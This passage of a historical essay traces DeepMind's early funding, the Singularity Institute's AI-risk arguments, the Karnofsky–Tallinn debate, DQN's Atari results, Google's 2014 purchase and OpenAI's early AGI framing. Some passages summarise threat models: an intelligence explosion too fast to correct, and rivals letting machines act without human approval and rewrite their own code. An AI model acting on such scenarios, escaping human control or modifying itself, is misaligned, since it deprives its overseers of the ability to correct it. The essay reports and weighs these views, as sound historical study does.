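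In Mallaby's biography, Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis talked him out of it. The newsletter AI Book Review repeats a comment from the biography in which Thiel compared investing in AI in Britain to investing in Cambodia. Hassabis now presents London as an advantage he had foreseen. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes him as saying he "knew we would have the field to ourselves for about four or five years" because American companies were overlooking British talent.

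He cannot have known that in 2010. Vicarious started the same year with some of the same backers, and by the end of 2012 large American firms were competing for the same researchers. His claim about talent is better supported, since Hodson also found that many of DeepMind's early hires came from Europe, where Google and Facebook were not yet recruiting.

### Too expensive and too mainstream

Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, also invested, and his partner Luke Nosek, another PayPal founder, joined DeepMind's board. The other backers included Elon Musk, the Internet entrepreneur Scott Banister and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype. Horizons Ventures, which invests the private fortune of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, invested as well. Most of this money belonged to people who had made it themselves and could invest it in an unusual idea without a committee's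 approval.

According to a review of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, which grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was clearly contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understood the complaint about price but thought that calling DeepMind too mainstream "sounds bizarre" for 2012.

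Thiel probably meant DeepMind's methods. He is very unlikely to have meant AGI, a term Müller and Bostrom were then keeping out of their questionnaire. In the autumn of 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies began to bid for the few people who could build such networks. An investor looking for neglected ideas would have noticed that one of DeepMind's main ideas was no longer neglected, and that the company's staff would soon cost much more.

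His partners seem to have had nearly the opposite worry. Mallaby writes that Founders Fund was to lead a $65 million round in 2013 but gave up the lead because DeepMind had no product or revenue and showed no sign of wanting either. A venture fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years, and nobody could promise AGI in that time or say what a company halfway to it would be worth. Founders Fund still contributed $9.2 million. Horizons Ventures, whose founder Solina Chau had got on well with Hassabis and liked the science, put in $13.6 million, and the round closed at a little over $25 million.

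Accounts differ on how much this hurt. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell itself. Mallaby thinks it had only enough to survive. The disagreement may be mostly about whether the money also had to pay for growth. At the $130,000 per programmer that Goertzel had budgeted in 2010, DeepMind's fifty or so researchers would have cost $6.5 million a year, and $25 million would have kept them for nearly four years. But Goertzel set that figure before the bidding for talent started, and Hassabis wanted a much larger laboratory. Millicosm says that he was spending half his time in California looking for money, and hated it.

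Mallaby's account of these years relies a good deal on Hassabis, whom he interviewed for more than thirty hours, though he told Ahmed's audience that he had also talked to about a hundred people around Hassabis. Thiel's reasons come from recollections more than ten years old, and an investor who stopped early has some motive to describe his decision as a matter of principle. The sums are harder to reinterpret in hindsight.

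### The Singularity Institute's case

The organisers of the Summit agreed with Hassabis that people could build AGI, so the thought of a company doing it alarmed them. They feared that AGI would come before anyone knew how to make it safe. Thiel, who paid for their conference, was worried instead that it would come too late.

Readers of the charity evaluator GiveWell had asked several times whether the Singularity Institute deserved a donation. In June 2010, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) described the Institute's mission as lowering the risks of creating an AI that leaves "human abilities far behind". The writer knew the Institute only from two blogs and from talking to its president, Michael Vassar, but was interested in its followers because many of them thought critically about how to do as much good as possible. The Institute's call for summer visitors, *Be a Visiting Fellow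 at the Singularity Institute* (2010), told applicants that the Institute contained most of the smartest people the call's writer had ever met. The visitors would help run the Summit.

Goertzel advised the Institute but disagreed with it. After his October 2010 estimate of what fast progress would cost drew hostile comments from its sympathisers, people emailed him to ask for a proper answer. He replied on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). In the copy put online by IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, he describes the Singularity Institute's idea as the claim that if he or anybody else trying to build advanced AGI succeeded, they would be "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". He added that he had very much enjoyed all the Summits.

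The argument for the scary idea starts with an intelligence explosion that may happen too fast for anyone to intervene. The final machine will pursue whatever goal it has in ways nobody foresaw, and people may suffer as a side effect, much as humans have wiped out species without meaning to. There will be no second attempt, so the goal has to be right at the start and stay the same while the machine rewrites its own code. Tests on a weak machine cannot show that a strong one will meet these conditions, so the Institute looked for a mathematical proof.

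Each step is debatable, and most of the AAAI panel had doubted the first. If a machine improved itself over decades, its makers could correct their mistakes along the way, and a proof in advance would matter much less.

Legg had accepted much of the argument but disagreed with the remedy. In "Funding safe AGI", a blog post of August 2009, he wrote that the Institute, as far as he could tell from outside, put its hope only in a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct system. He called this "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail. He proposed that the Institute act like a venture capital firm for AGI, backing several promising teams, dropping those that made no progress and taking on new ones. General ideas about safety would develop in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, everyone would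 concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

Legg's plan avoids a weakness of the Institute's, that a proof about an abstract machine may not apply to the one somebody builds. But it depends on recognising serious progress in time, and on a team close to success being willing to slow down. Yudkowsky doubted that outsiders could help at that point. In an October 2013 discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said he "never held out much hope" for approaching some random AGI project thirty years on and handing it results that would make its AI safe. This is a good objection to outsiders arriving late, but it is weaker against Legg's plan, because his parent organisation would have funded the teams from the beginning and could have set conditions.

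Nobody set up the organisation Legg had in mind, and within about a year he had committed his own career to one company. The LessWrong review quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that AI would be safest in the hands of a single group. Hassabis imagined elite scientists working in a secluded research centre. On this point he was closer to the Institute than to Legg, his co-founder, though he relied on the quality of the scientists while the Institute wanted a proof.

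Goertzel took a third position. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI, but they denied that the only options were to throttle research or plunge ahead recklessly. They suggested ways to make a good outcome more likely. This conclusion suited them, since both were building an AGI at Novamente. But if no guarantee is possible, the Institute's rule that developers must have one first would require them to stop.

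The Vicarious investment gave the Institute's sympathisers a more concrete worry. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a post on the same forum, supposes that the $15 million Good Ventures and Founders Fund had put into the company sets off $450 million of similar projects over ten years, with a third of the money going to basic work on AGI itself. At about $100,000 per person per year, that would fund some 1,500 years of work, nine times the labour in Goertzel's five-year plan. The post treats this as one of the worst cases if AGI was already possible, because any team with something that looked like progress could easily raise more. DeepMind found raising money harder than that in 2013, when it failed to raise $65 million despite having made a good deal of progress.

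### Karnofsky's doubts

The most probing criticism of the Institute came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who did not think AGI absurd. He phoned Jaan Tallinn on 10 May 2011, and they continued arguing by email until late June. Tallinn supported the Institute and credited it with first bringing the problem to his attention. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*.

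Tallinn put the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". He said this gave him the outlook of a terminally ill patient, who searches for a cure even when the chances are poor. He gave AGI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two decades, which Karnofsky said did not sound unreasonable. But Karnofsky doubted that anyone could usefully prepare so early, and compared it to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. He expected many powerful narrow systems to come before AGI, and thought a team using them could quickly redo and surpass whatever the Institute had done without them. Amodei thought the Institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they probably would not apply to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one so different from what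 they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off.

Karnofsky also questioned whether an AGI had to take actions itself. He described one that would work like Google Maps, which recommends a route but does not drive the car. The program would take a goal from its user, predict the result of each possible action, score each result against the goal, and display the action with the best score. Only the prediction step would need abilities beyond those of existing computers and people. Since the program would only calculate and report, he argued, it would not matter whether its own goals were friendly. The danger would come from greedy or malicious users, who would have no interest in the Institute's research.

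Tallinn answered that adding a short program to carry out each recommendation as it appeared would turn the adviser into an agent. Karnofsky conceded that this was probably so. Tallinn then argued that groups with rival machines would be under pressure to run them without waiting for a human and to let them improve their own code. Karnofsky thought an owner would be afraid to do this and would have little need to, because a machine good enough to improve itself could already supply weapons or cures. Near the end, Tallinn said the Institute's work would be worthless only if the first AGI was of the Google Maps kind, it calculated without side effects, and nobody could ever use it to make an AGI of another kind. He put the chance of all three at less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but captured his main intuitions.

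Tallinn had the stronger argument on this point. Karnofsky gave good reasons why a careful owner would keep a human in charge, but his argument required every owner to be careful, or the first owner to be careful and then stop the rest. He also wrote that most programs that outperformed people were closer to being written by humans than to having taught themselves from the rules and a simulated world. This was accurate in 2011, but DeepMind was then working on programs that taught themselves. Hodson describes a later DeepMind program that learned chess from scratch and became the strongest player ever after nine hours of playing against itself. Karnofsky had allowed for such a result, since the rules of chess are fully known. He thought self-teaching would fail for general intelligence because it would need a perfect simulation of the whole world, and success at a board game could not disprove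 this.

He was also struggling to judge the Institute's staff. He saw few technical credentials, and thought that people with unique insight into AGI ought to be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation, which would earn them money and prestige and test their ideas. Tallinn compared this to demanding a commercial by-product from the search for a cure, though he considered products an obvious tactic for a company. When Amodei suggested that Google or Facebook might change everyone's view of intelligence, Tallinn said that, apart from Google, he would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups. Tallinn became a backer of DeepMind, a start-up run by a neuroscientist.

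Such by-products had become the main work at Adaptive A.I., a drawback that Karnofsky did not mention. But the Institute had nothing like DeepMind's games, on which outsiders could see a program improve, so they had to judge the Institute by its arguments.

### Press coverage and the sceptics

Journalists who wrote about the Summits tended to be interested in the predictions. The New Atlantis (2009) ran live commentary on the 2009 meeting on its blog about futurists. Its writer joked about Goertzel's long hair and jeans and made fun of his predicted dates. Goertzel had given a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", with the condition that people really tried, and in 2009 he said that seven years were left, which kept the date at 2016. The writer made a more substantive remark about a talk on Hutter's ideal agent AIXI. The speaker concluded that some AGI research had become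 a form of science, and the writer took this as an admission that everything done so far had been engineering.

The 2010 Summit reached a much larger public through Lev Grossman's cover story for TIME in February 2011, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Grossman thought the Singularity deserved to be taken seriously as a hypothesis about the future, but his subject was Kurzweil. He described the Summit's audience as including neuroscientists, an expert on the intelligence of grey parrots and the magician James Randi. Hodson remarks that Hassabis's lecture seemed underwhelming next to talks with titles such as "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies".

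In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known sceptical reply, "The Singularity Isn't Near", in *Technology Review*. Kurzweil had predicted the Singularity for 2045 by projecting the growth of computing power. Allen and Greaves objected that faster machines would need software to match, which nobody could write before scientists understood in detail how human thought works. They did not expect this understanding to grow exponentially, because the more researchers learn about a complicated natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They called this effect the complexity brake. Allen had founded a brain research institute and had seen how slowly such knowledge accumulates. Kurzweil replied within days that they had underestimated progress in software, and that the brain's design could not be as complex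 as they supposed because the genome that specifies it holds a limited amount of information.

Hassabis could have agreed with half of what Allen and Greaves wrote, since he too was looking to the brain for the missing ideas. But he wanted only the brain's general methods, so the complexity brake mattered less to his plan. Allen and Greaves had a strong case against using hardware to predict a date, but it did not apply well to a company that proposed to begin with Pong.

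The press had little reason to notice DeepMind at first. The August 2010 interview appeared on Kurzweil's site, and the fullest report of the lecture came from a blogger who followed Numenta. Some newspapers may have mentioned DeepMind before 2014, but the company had no product to review and did not publish its Atari results until December 2013. Google bought it the next month, and general reporters then had both a result and a price to write about.

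### Money and scientific standing

DeepMind's connection with the Singularity clearly helped it raise money. The man who paid for the Summit provided 70 per cent of the first round, and Tallinn came from the same circle. Yudkowsky, the Institute's chief theorist, apparently made the introduction. It is odd that he helped a company start work that his Institute thought likely to end in disaster. He may have preferred AGI developers who listened to him, and Legg at least shared his fears.

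Evidence of harm to DeepMind's scientific standing is harder to find. The founders had reason to expect such harm, given the AAAI panel's opinion of futurists, and they were careful with their wording. Researchers with other good options joined anyway. One was Koray Kavukcuoglu, a student of the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, who joined in the early days and took over from Hassabis as head of the company in August 2026, according to *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026). Others may have stayed away because of the Summit, but there is no record of people who never applied.

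Hassabis also had a successful game and a widely cited paper on memory, which a sceptic had to weigh against the people he associated with. An introduction at the Summit helped someone with that kind of record most. Goertzel had spoken at the Summits and advised the Institute for years, but two months after Hassabis spoke briefly with Thiel, Goertzel was still looking for the $25 million he wanted.

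## Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014

Between 2010 and 2014, DeepMind's technical approach went from unfashionable to sought after. Neural networks, layers of simple units whose connections change with training, set records in speech recognition and then, with AlexNet in 2012, in image recognition. Earlier programs had mostly depended on features that engineers chose by hand, but the new networks learned useful features from the raw sound or picture when given enough labelled examples.

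DeepMind applied the same kind of network to Atari games and reused some of the AlexNet software. Its program cropped each screen to a square only because that code, written for graphics chips, required square images.

### One program, many games

A month before the sale, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) described a program that learned seven games. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had combined reinforcement learning with a neural network about twenty years earlier, teaching itself to play backgammon at a superhuman level. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and draughts went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Others showed that a network's estimates could diverge instead of settling, so most of the field turned to simpler formulas.

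DeepMind's program, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates a quantity Q for each action open to the player. Q is the total future reward the player can expect after taking that action and then playing as well as possible. The correct values satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

where s is the present situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that follows. The maximum is over the actions a′ available there, E averages over chance, and γ, a number slightly below one, makes distant rewards count for less. After a move, the program can compare its estimate with the reward it received plus its own estimate for the next screen. Training changes the connections to shrink the difference. The program usually takes the action it rates highest, but sometimes acts at random so that it keeps finding alternatives.

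To keep the estimates stable, the program stores its last million experiences and trains on small random samples of them. Otherwise it would learn from long runs of nearly identical screens. This method resembles the replay during sleep that Hassabis had described in 2010, and neuroscience may have drawn him to it. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) compared it to activity in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. But in 2013 Mnih and colleagues had credited the method to a 1993 report on robots by Long-Ji Lin and justified it on engineering grounds.

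The team used the same network design, learning method and settings for every game, with one exception. The program normally looked at every fourth frame, but in Space Invaders this made the blinking lasers invisible, so there it looked at every third. The human expert's scores came after about two hours of play on each game.

| Game | Random play | Human expert | DQN (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
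| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 |

The program beat the expert on three games and came fairly close on a fourth. It was far behind on the other three, and the team's explanation was that these games required long-term strategies.

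In February 2015, after Google had bought DeepMind, *Nature* published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, in which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested the method on a larger set of 49 games. They enlarged the network and added a second copy of it, updated only at intervals, to give the first a steadier training target. The program outscored the best earlier learning methods on 43 games and reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29.

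### How general the result was

The *Nature* team described its aim, a single algorithm that could develop a wide range of abilities, as "a central goal of general artificial intelligence", citing Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper. The best evidence of progress towards it is that the method worked on many games for which nobody had tuned it. The team adjusted the program's settings informally on five games, then used the same settings for the other 44.

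However, they trained a separate network for each game. This is not a defect under Legg and Hutter's formula, which scores an agent on how well it does in each environment when it starts afresh and has to learn there. It is also compatible with Goertzel and Wang's definition of AGI, which is based on the potential to learn. But in 2011 Legg had also asked for a machine that could transfer its understanding from one game to another, and DQN did not do this. Although Breakout and Pong both involve hitting a ball with a bat, the network trained on one game used nothing learned by the network trained on the other.

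DQN also learned slowly, playing each game for the equivalent of 38 days, while the human tester practised for about two hours. The comparison slightly favours the tester, who already had years of experience with moving objects and other games, but the ability to use old knowledge in a new task is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

The formula for Q may partly explain why the program did badly at games that need long plans. The team set γ at 0.99, and the program chose an action about fifteen times a second, so a reward seven seconds away counted for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away for about 0.01 per cent. Mnih and colleagues wrote that Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things in the right order before scoring, remained a major challenge. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, researchers in 2020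 reported success across 57 Atari games, using an additional controller to guide learning in the different games.

In Breakout, DQN learned to tunnel through one side of the wall and bounce the ball along the top, destroying many bricks from behind. Hassabis often showed this to audiences. Hodson objects that the program would fail if the bat were moved even slightly higher, and would need thousands more rounds of training to recover. He adds that outside games there is rarely a score to learn from. Both objections are fair, but the second matters more for AGI, because a company can vary the bat's position during training but cannot easily write down a score for running a hospital.

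### The sale

According to Hodson, Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google, so the talks began well before the first Atari paper came out. Google must have relied on private demonstrations, the quality of the staff, or both.

Reports of the price differed from the start. The technology site Re/code broke the story and reported $400 million, according to ETCentric's *Deep Learning*. Efrati's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014) put the price above $500 million. Google confirmed the purchase on 27 January but would not disclose the price, according to AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Hodson later reported $600 million, and also mentions payments that depended on people staying, which may explain some of the gap. Even at the lowest figure, Google paid about $8 million for each of DeepMind's roughly fifty employees.

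Facebook was in serious talks with DeepMind in late 2013. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg offered more than Google did. In the accompanying interview, Hassabis agreed that "in some ways we were sort of underselling" and said he had cared about the mission, not the money. He chose Google mostly because he thought its enormous computing power would speed up progress towards AGI. He recalled telling Larry Page, Google's chief executive, that DeepMind might be the most important acquisition Google had ever made.

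This explanation is convenient, since the importance of computing power was much more obvious in 2026 than in 2013. But Hassabis had good reason to want a wealthy parent company, because his 2013 funding round had fallen far short of its target and selling to Google could free him from raising money again. Page was also sympathetic to DeepMind's aim. Hodson reports that Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s and that Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

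### Who would control an AGI

Efrati reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Five years later Hodson described a stronger arrangement, based on the account of a person familiar with the deal. According to this person, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which London barristers drafted, before the sale. It gave the Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology that DeepMind created, so Google could not take over the technology on its own authority. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, but neither company published the board's membership.

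If the account is right, Google accepted in a contract that AGI might exist one day and that a parent company should not have sole control of it. That is better evidence that Google took the goal seriously than anything in its brief public confirmation. But the clause applied only to AGI, and people disagreed about what the term meant. Anyone enforcing the clause would have had to show that a particular program qualified, and Google could have objected that an impressive program for one task did not.

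DeepMind's health work showed how little protection its other projects had. In 2016 Suleyman promised that patient data from British hospitals would never be linked with Google accounts or services, and he appointed an independent panel to review the work. In November 2018 Google moved the health team into a new Google division, and DeepMind gave the hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said contracts would transfer only with the hospitals' consent. One member of the panel had already resigned, fearing that the panel existed only for show.

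DeepMind was in a weak position to resist. It lost £282 million in 2017, and its only shareholder also supplied its main income, £54 million that year for services to companies in Google's parent group.

The founders nevertheless spent years asking for more autonomy. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the options they sought included a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks. Hassabis said a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the research and its uses.

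That outcome is hard to reconcile with the view of Hodson's source, who thought the 2014 contract gave DeepMind "solid legal backing". The contract may still have been in force but applied only to a future AGI, which would have left the founders with no say over the powerful systems they were building in the meantime. Either way, they did not get the general independence they wanted.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain. Hassabis, who had been drawn to Google by its computing power, explained to Fortune that even Google did not have enough for two leading projects. After he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reported that several engineers feared the remaining firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this, saying that DeepMind kept its research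 autonomy.

### The wording in public

At the time of the sale, DeepMind's website was a single page. On it, the company wrote that it combined machine learning and systems neuroscience to build "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms", and mentioned games, e-commerce and simulations as uses. DeepMind was describing Hassabis's 2010 approach, but without using the term AGI or making any comparison with people.

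In February 2015, DeepMind described its work differently to different readers. In *Nature*, the team wrote of "general artificial intelligence", a more cautious ordering of the words in AGI, and of "human-level control", which it measured by game scores. On Google's research blog, Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN a "general purpose learning agent". They suggested first that such technology might let the Google app plan a backpacking trip, and then that it might lead to discoveries in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics. The post kept DeepMind's order of "solve intelligence" and then "everything else", but added a consumer product.

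Hassabis had hesitated to say aloud in 2010 that his goal was AGI, but as a Google executive he soon became less reserved with journalists. In an interview with the *Observer* early in 2016, which Hodson quotes, he named cancer, climate change, energy and financial systems among the subjects he expected AGI to master.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in Seoul. Hodson writes that 280 million people watched and that the victory came a decade earlier than experts had predicted. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves and improved by playing against itself.

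AlphaGo was a narrower result than DQN, which used one method for 49 Atari games. Like Deep Blue, it could play only one game. But far more people noticed AlphaGo, because many had expected Go to remain beyond machines, while few cared how well a computer played Atari games. It did more for the standing of AGI than any other demonstration.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, immediately objected to a Slashdot post claiming that nobody needed big new breakthroughs to reach "true AI". Information Age's *DeepMind's AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook's AI chief* reports that he called the claim "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong". He argued that people and animals learn mostly without labelled examples or a score, and that this unsupervised learning was the main part of intelligence. In eTeknix's *Facebook Head of AI Says the Current Level of Intelligence*, he praises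 the engineering of AlphaGo but says machines are "not even close to a rat" in general intelligence.

LeCun worked for Facebook, which had lost DeepMind to Google, but rivalry was not the only reason for his warnings. A year before the match, in IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, he had complained about people who said that deep learning worked "just like the brain". He thought such claims led to hype, and that exaggeration had caused earlier collapses in AI funding. Some DeepMind researchers told Hodson anonymously that they also doubted that mastering simulated games would lead to AGI.

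### Results or money

In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis credited DQN, AlphaGo and advances at other laboratories with reviving what had been a "very unfashionable area" in 2010. In 2026 he called AlphaGo the starting gun for the modern AI era, and said OpenAI's founders had watched the match and wanted a part in it. They may have watched it, but they had announced OpenAI in December 2015, three months before the match. Google's purchase of DeepMind is more likely to have prompted them.

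The order of events also suggests that results alone did not earn DeepMind its standing. General reporters first wrote about the company because of its price, when it had published results on only seven Atari games. But Google and Facebook were bidding because neural networks had started to win contests, so results had already raised the price. Money had much less effect without comparable results. Vicarious was well funded to pursue a similar goal but gained nothing like DeepMind's standing.

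After 2014, DeepMind's reputation is hard to separate from Google's backing, because Google's computers helped produce the results that people admired. Hodson estimated that AlphaGo's training took the equivalent of thousands of years of human play. DeepMind could hardly have afforded the computing for that on its 2013 funding.

The goal received more serious attention, but researchers did not agree that it was near. In April 2017 LeCun, a leading sceptic, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "we're still quite far from building artificial general intelligence" (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). His objection was about timing, and he used a term that Müller and Bostrom had left out of their questionnaire five years earlier because they feared it would put researchers off.

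## OpenAI's definition of AGI and the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, did not use the term AGI when it announced its founding in December 2015. By the time LeCun used the term in 2017, OpenAI's founders had been using it among themselves for about a year. In April 2018 they made it central to a charter, which gave their own definition. By 2019 a contract with Microsoft contained nearly the same definition, and a great deal of money depended on it.

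### The 2015 launch text

In its announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit whose goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. The signatories were Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to create AlexNet before going to Google. The founders recalled that people had once expected work on chess to lead to human-level intelligence, but the solution had turned out much less general than they hoped. Deep learning made them more optimistic because one technique now gave the best results on many different problems. They wrote that current systems had "impressive but narrow capabilities". They expected researchers to keep reducing the limits and, in the extreme case, machines to "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual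 task".

The founders described what is essentially AGI, but called it "human-level AI", as Nilsson had. Unlike Hassabis, they did not say they would build it. They thought it was hard to predict when it might come within reach, and said that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. They hoped OpenAI would become that institution.

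Sam Altman and Elon Musk stated the aim more directly in private. In June 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed to Musk a laboratory that would "create the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought the exchange to light, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* lists it among the court exhibits. By April 2016 Musk was telling the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia that OpenAI's goal was "developing safe AGI".

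The audience probably explains some of the difference. While drafting the announcement with Altman, Musk wrote that its whole point was to attract top talent. The term "AGI" could still put researchers off. But Müller and Bostrom had avoided "human-level" for the same reason, so if the founders were trying not to put researchers off, they did not choose their words very carefully.

Later accounts date OpenAI's use of the term "AGI" to 2015. *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column in The Daily Star, says the founders had the 2018 definition from the start. The Verge lists articles of incorporation filed on 8 December 2015 whose stated purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The Verge probably quoted a later version of the articles, because this wording nearly matches the 2018 charter. The programmer Simon Willison,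 who compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings, also found that the 2016 filing still referred to advancing digital intelligence.

OpenAI's launch announcement exists in two versions. In the version now on OpenAI's website, the founders hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015) posted a copy in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the launch for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. That copy has "as is possible safely" instead of "as possible".

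### How people received the launch

Most reporters began with the money. Higginbotham's *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (2015) opened with technology giants spending $1 billion on a technology already used in self-driving cars, facial recognition and online advertising. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) named the entrepreneurs behind the project, including Musk and Peter Thiel, who had both invested in DeepMind, and called Sutskever a wunderkind. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) came closest to the founders' private concerns, with a subheading about preventing "an AI superpower takeover".

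Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. According to an OpenAI statement reported by Fortune (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, well short of the announced $1 billion. OpenAI had said in its launch announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the next few years.

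Altman remembers a much worse reception. In an interview with Lex Fridman in March 2023, he said people thought the founders were insane when they announced at the end of 2015 that they would work on AGI. He also said an eminent scientist at a large industrial laboratory had sent reporters private messages belittling the founders. Such messages may well have existed, since they would not have shown up in the articles. But the founders had not announced that they would work on AGI, and readers would have had to infer it from a sentence about an extreme case.

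Altman's own letters also cast some doubt on his account. In December 2015 he warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill the project, and proposed raising salaries. A rival might laugh at a laboratory's goal and still want its staff, but people in the field evidently did not regard the founders as cranks. Altman's memory resembles Legg's and Hassabis's, and he has the same motive for remembering it that way. His account is less convincing than theirs because OpenAI started with famous backers, nearly two years after Google bought DeepMind.

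### What the founders wrote about DeepMind

OpenAI began largely as a reaction to DeepMind. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". That November Musk suggested calling the laboratory Freemind, to convey the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

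In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and was "actually very dangerous". Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, who replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Sutskever thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, and possibly the medium term. Musk agreed, answering "Yup." A month earlier, OpenAI's launch announcement had promised to strongly encourage researchers to publish their work and had set no time limit on this.

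Musk's fears grew over the following year. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would likely pass 10 per cent within two or three years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, he wrote that year that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The article also attributes the phrase "AGI dictatorship" to him, but it comes from a letter that Brockman and Sutskever sent him in September 2017. They agreed with Musk that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and told him that the for-profit company he was then demanding to control would let him do the same. Musk ended the talks within minutes, and he left the board in February 2018.

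Some of these letters first appeared in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a blog post that OpenAI (2024) published to answer Musk's lawsuit, so it chose the ones that helped its case. It also removed some names. In December 2018, Musk complained that humanity's future was in the hands of "Demis", a name that appears in the trial exhibit but is blank in OpenAI's version. Both sides had reasons to be selective, but they could not rewrite the letters afterwards, so the letters are better evidence than interviews.

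The letters also show what the founders meant by AGI before they defined it in public. In February 2016 Musk thought that machines mainly needed to master concepts, much as Hassabis had argued in 2010. Sutskever told him that full human-level AI also required learning without labelled examples, transferring knowledge between tasks and learning over a lifetime. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to him that the missing ideas included how to use an understanding of one thing to learn another, make a system curious, train it to find the causes of things as a scientist does, and have it adapt to situations it had never met. He thought researchers would find the algorithms if they had fast enough computers. He expected the hardware for AGI to cost less than $10 billion, which was four hundred times what Goertzel had asked for in 2010.

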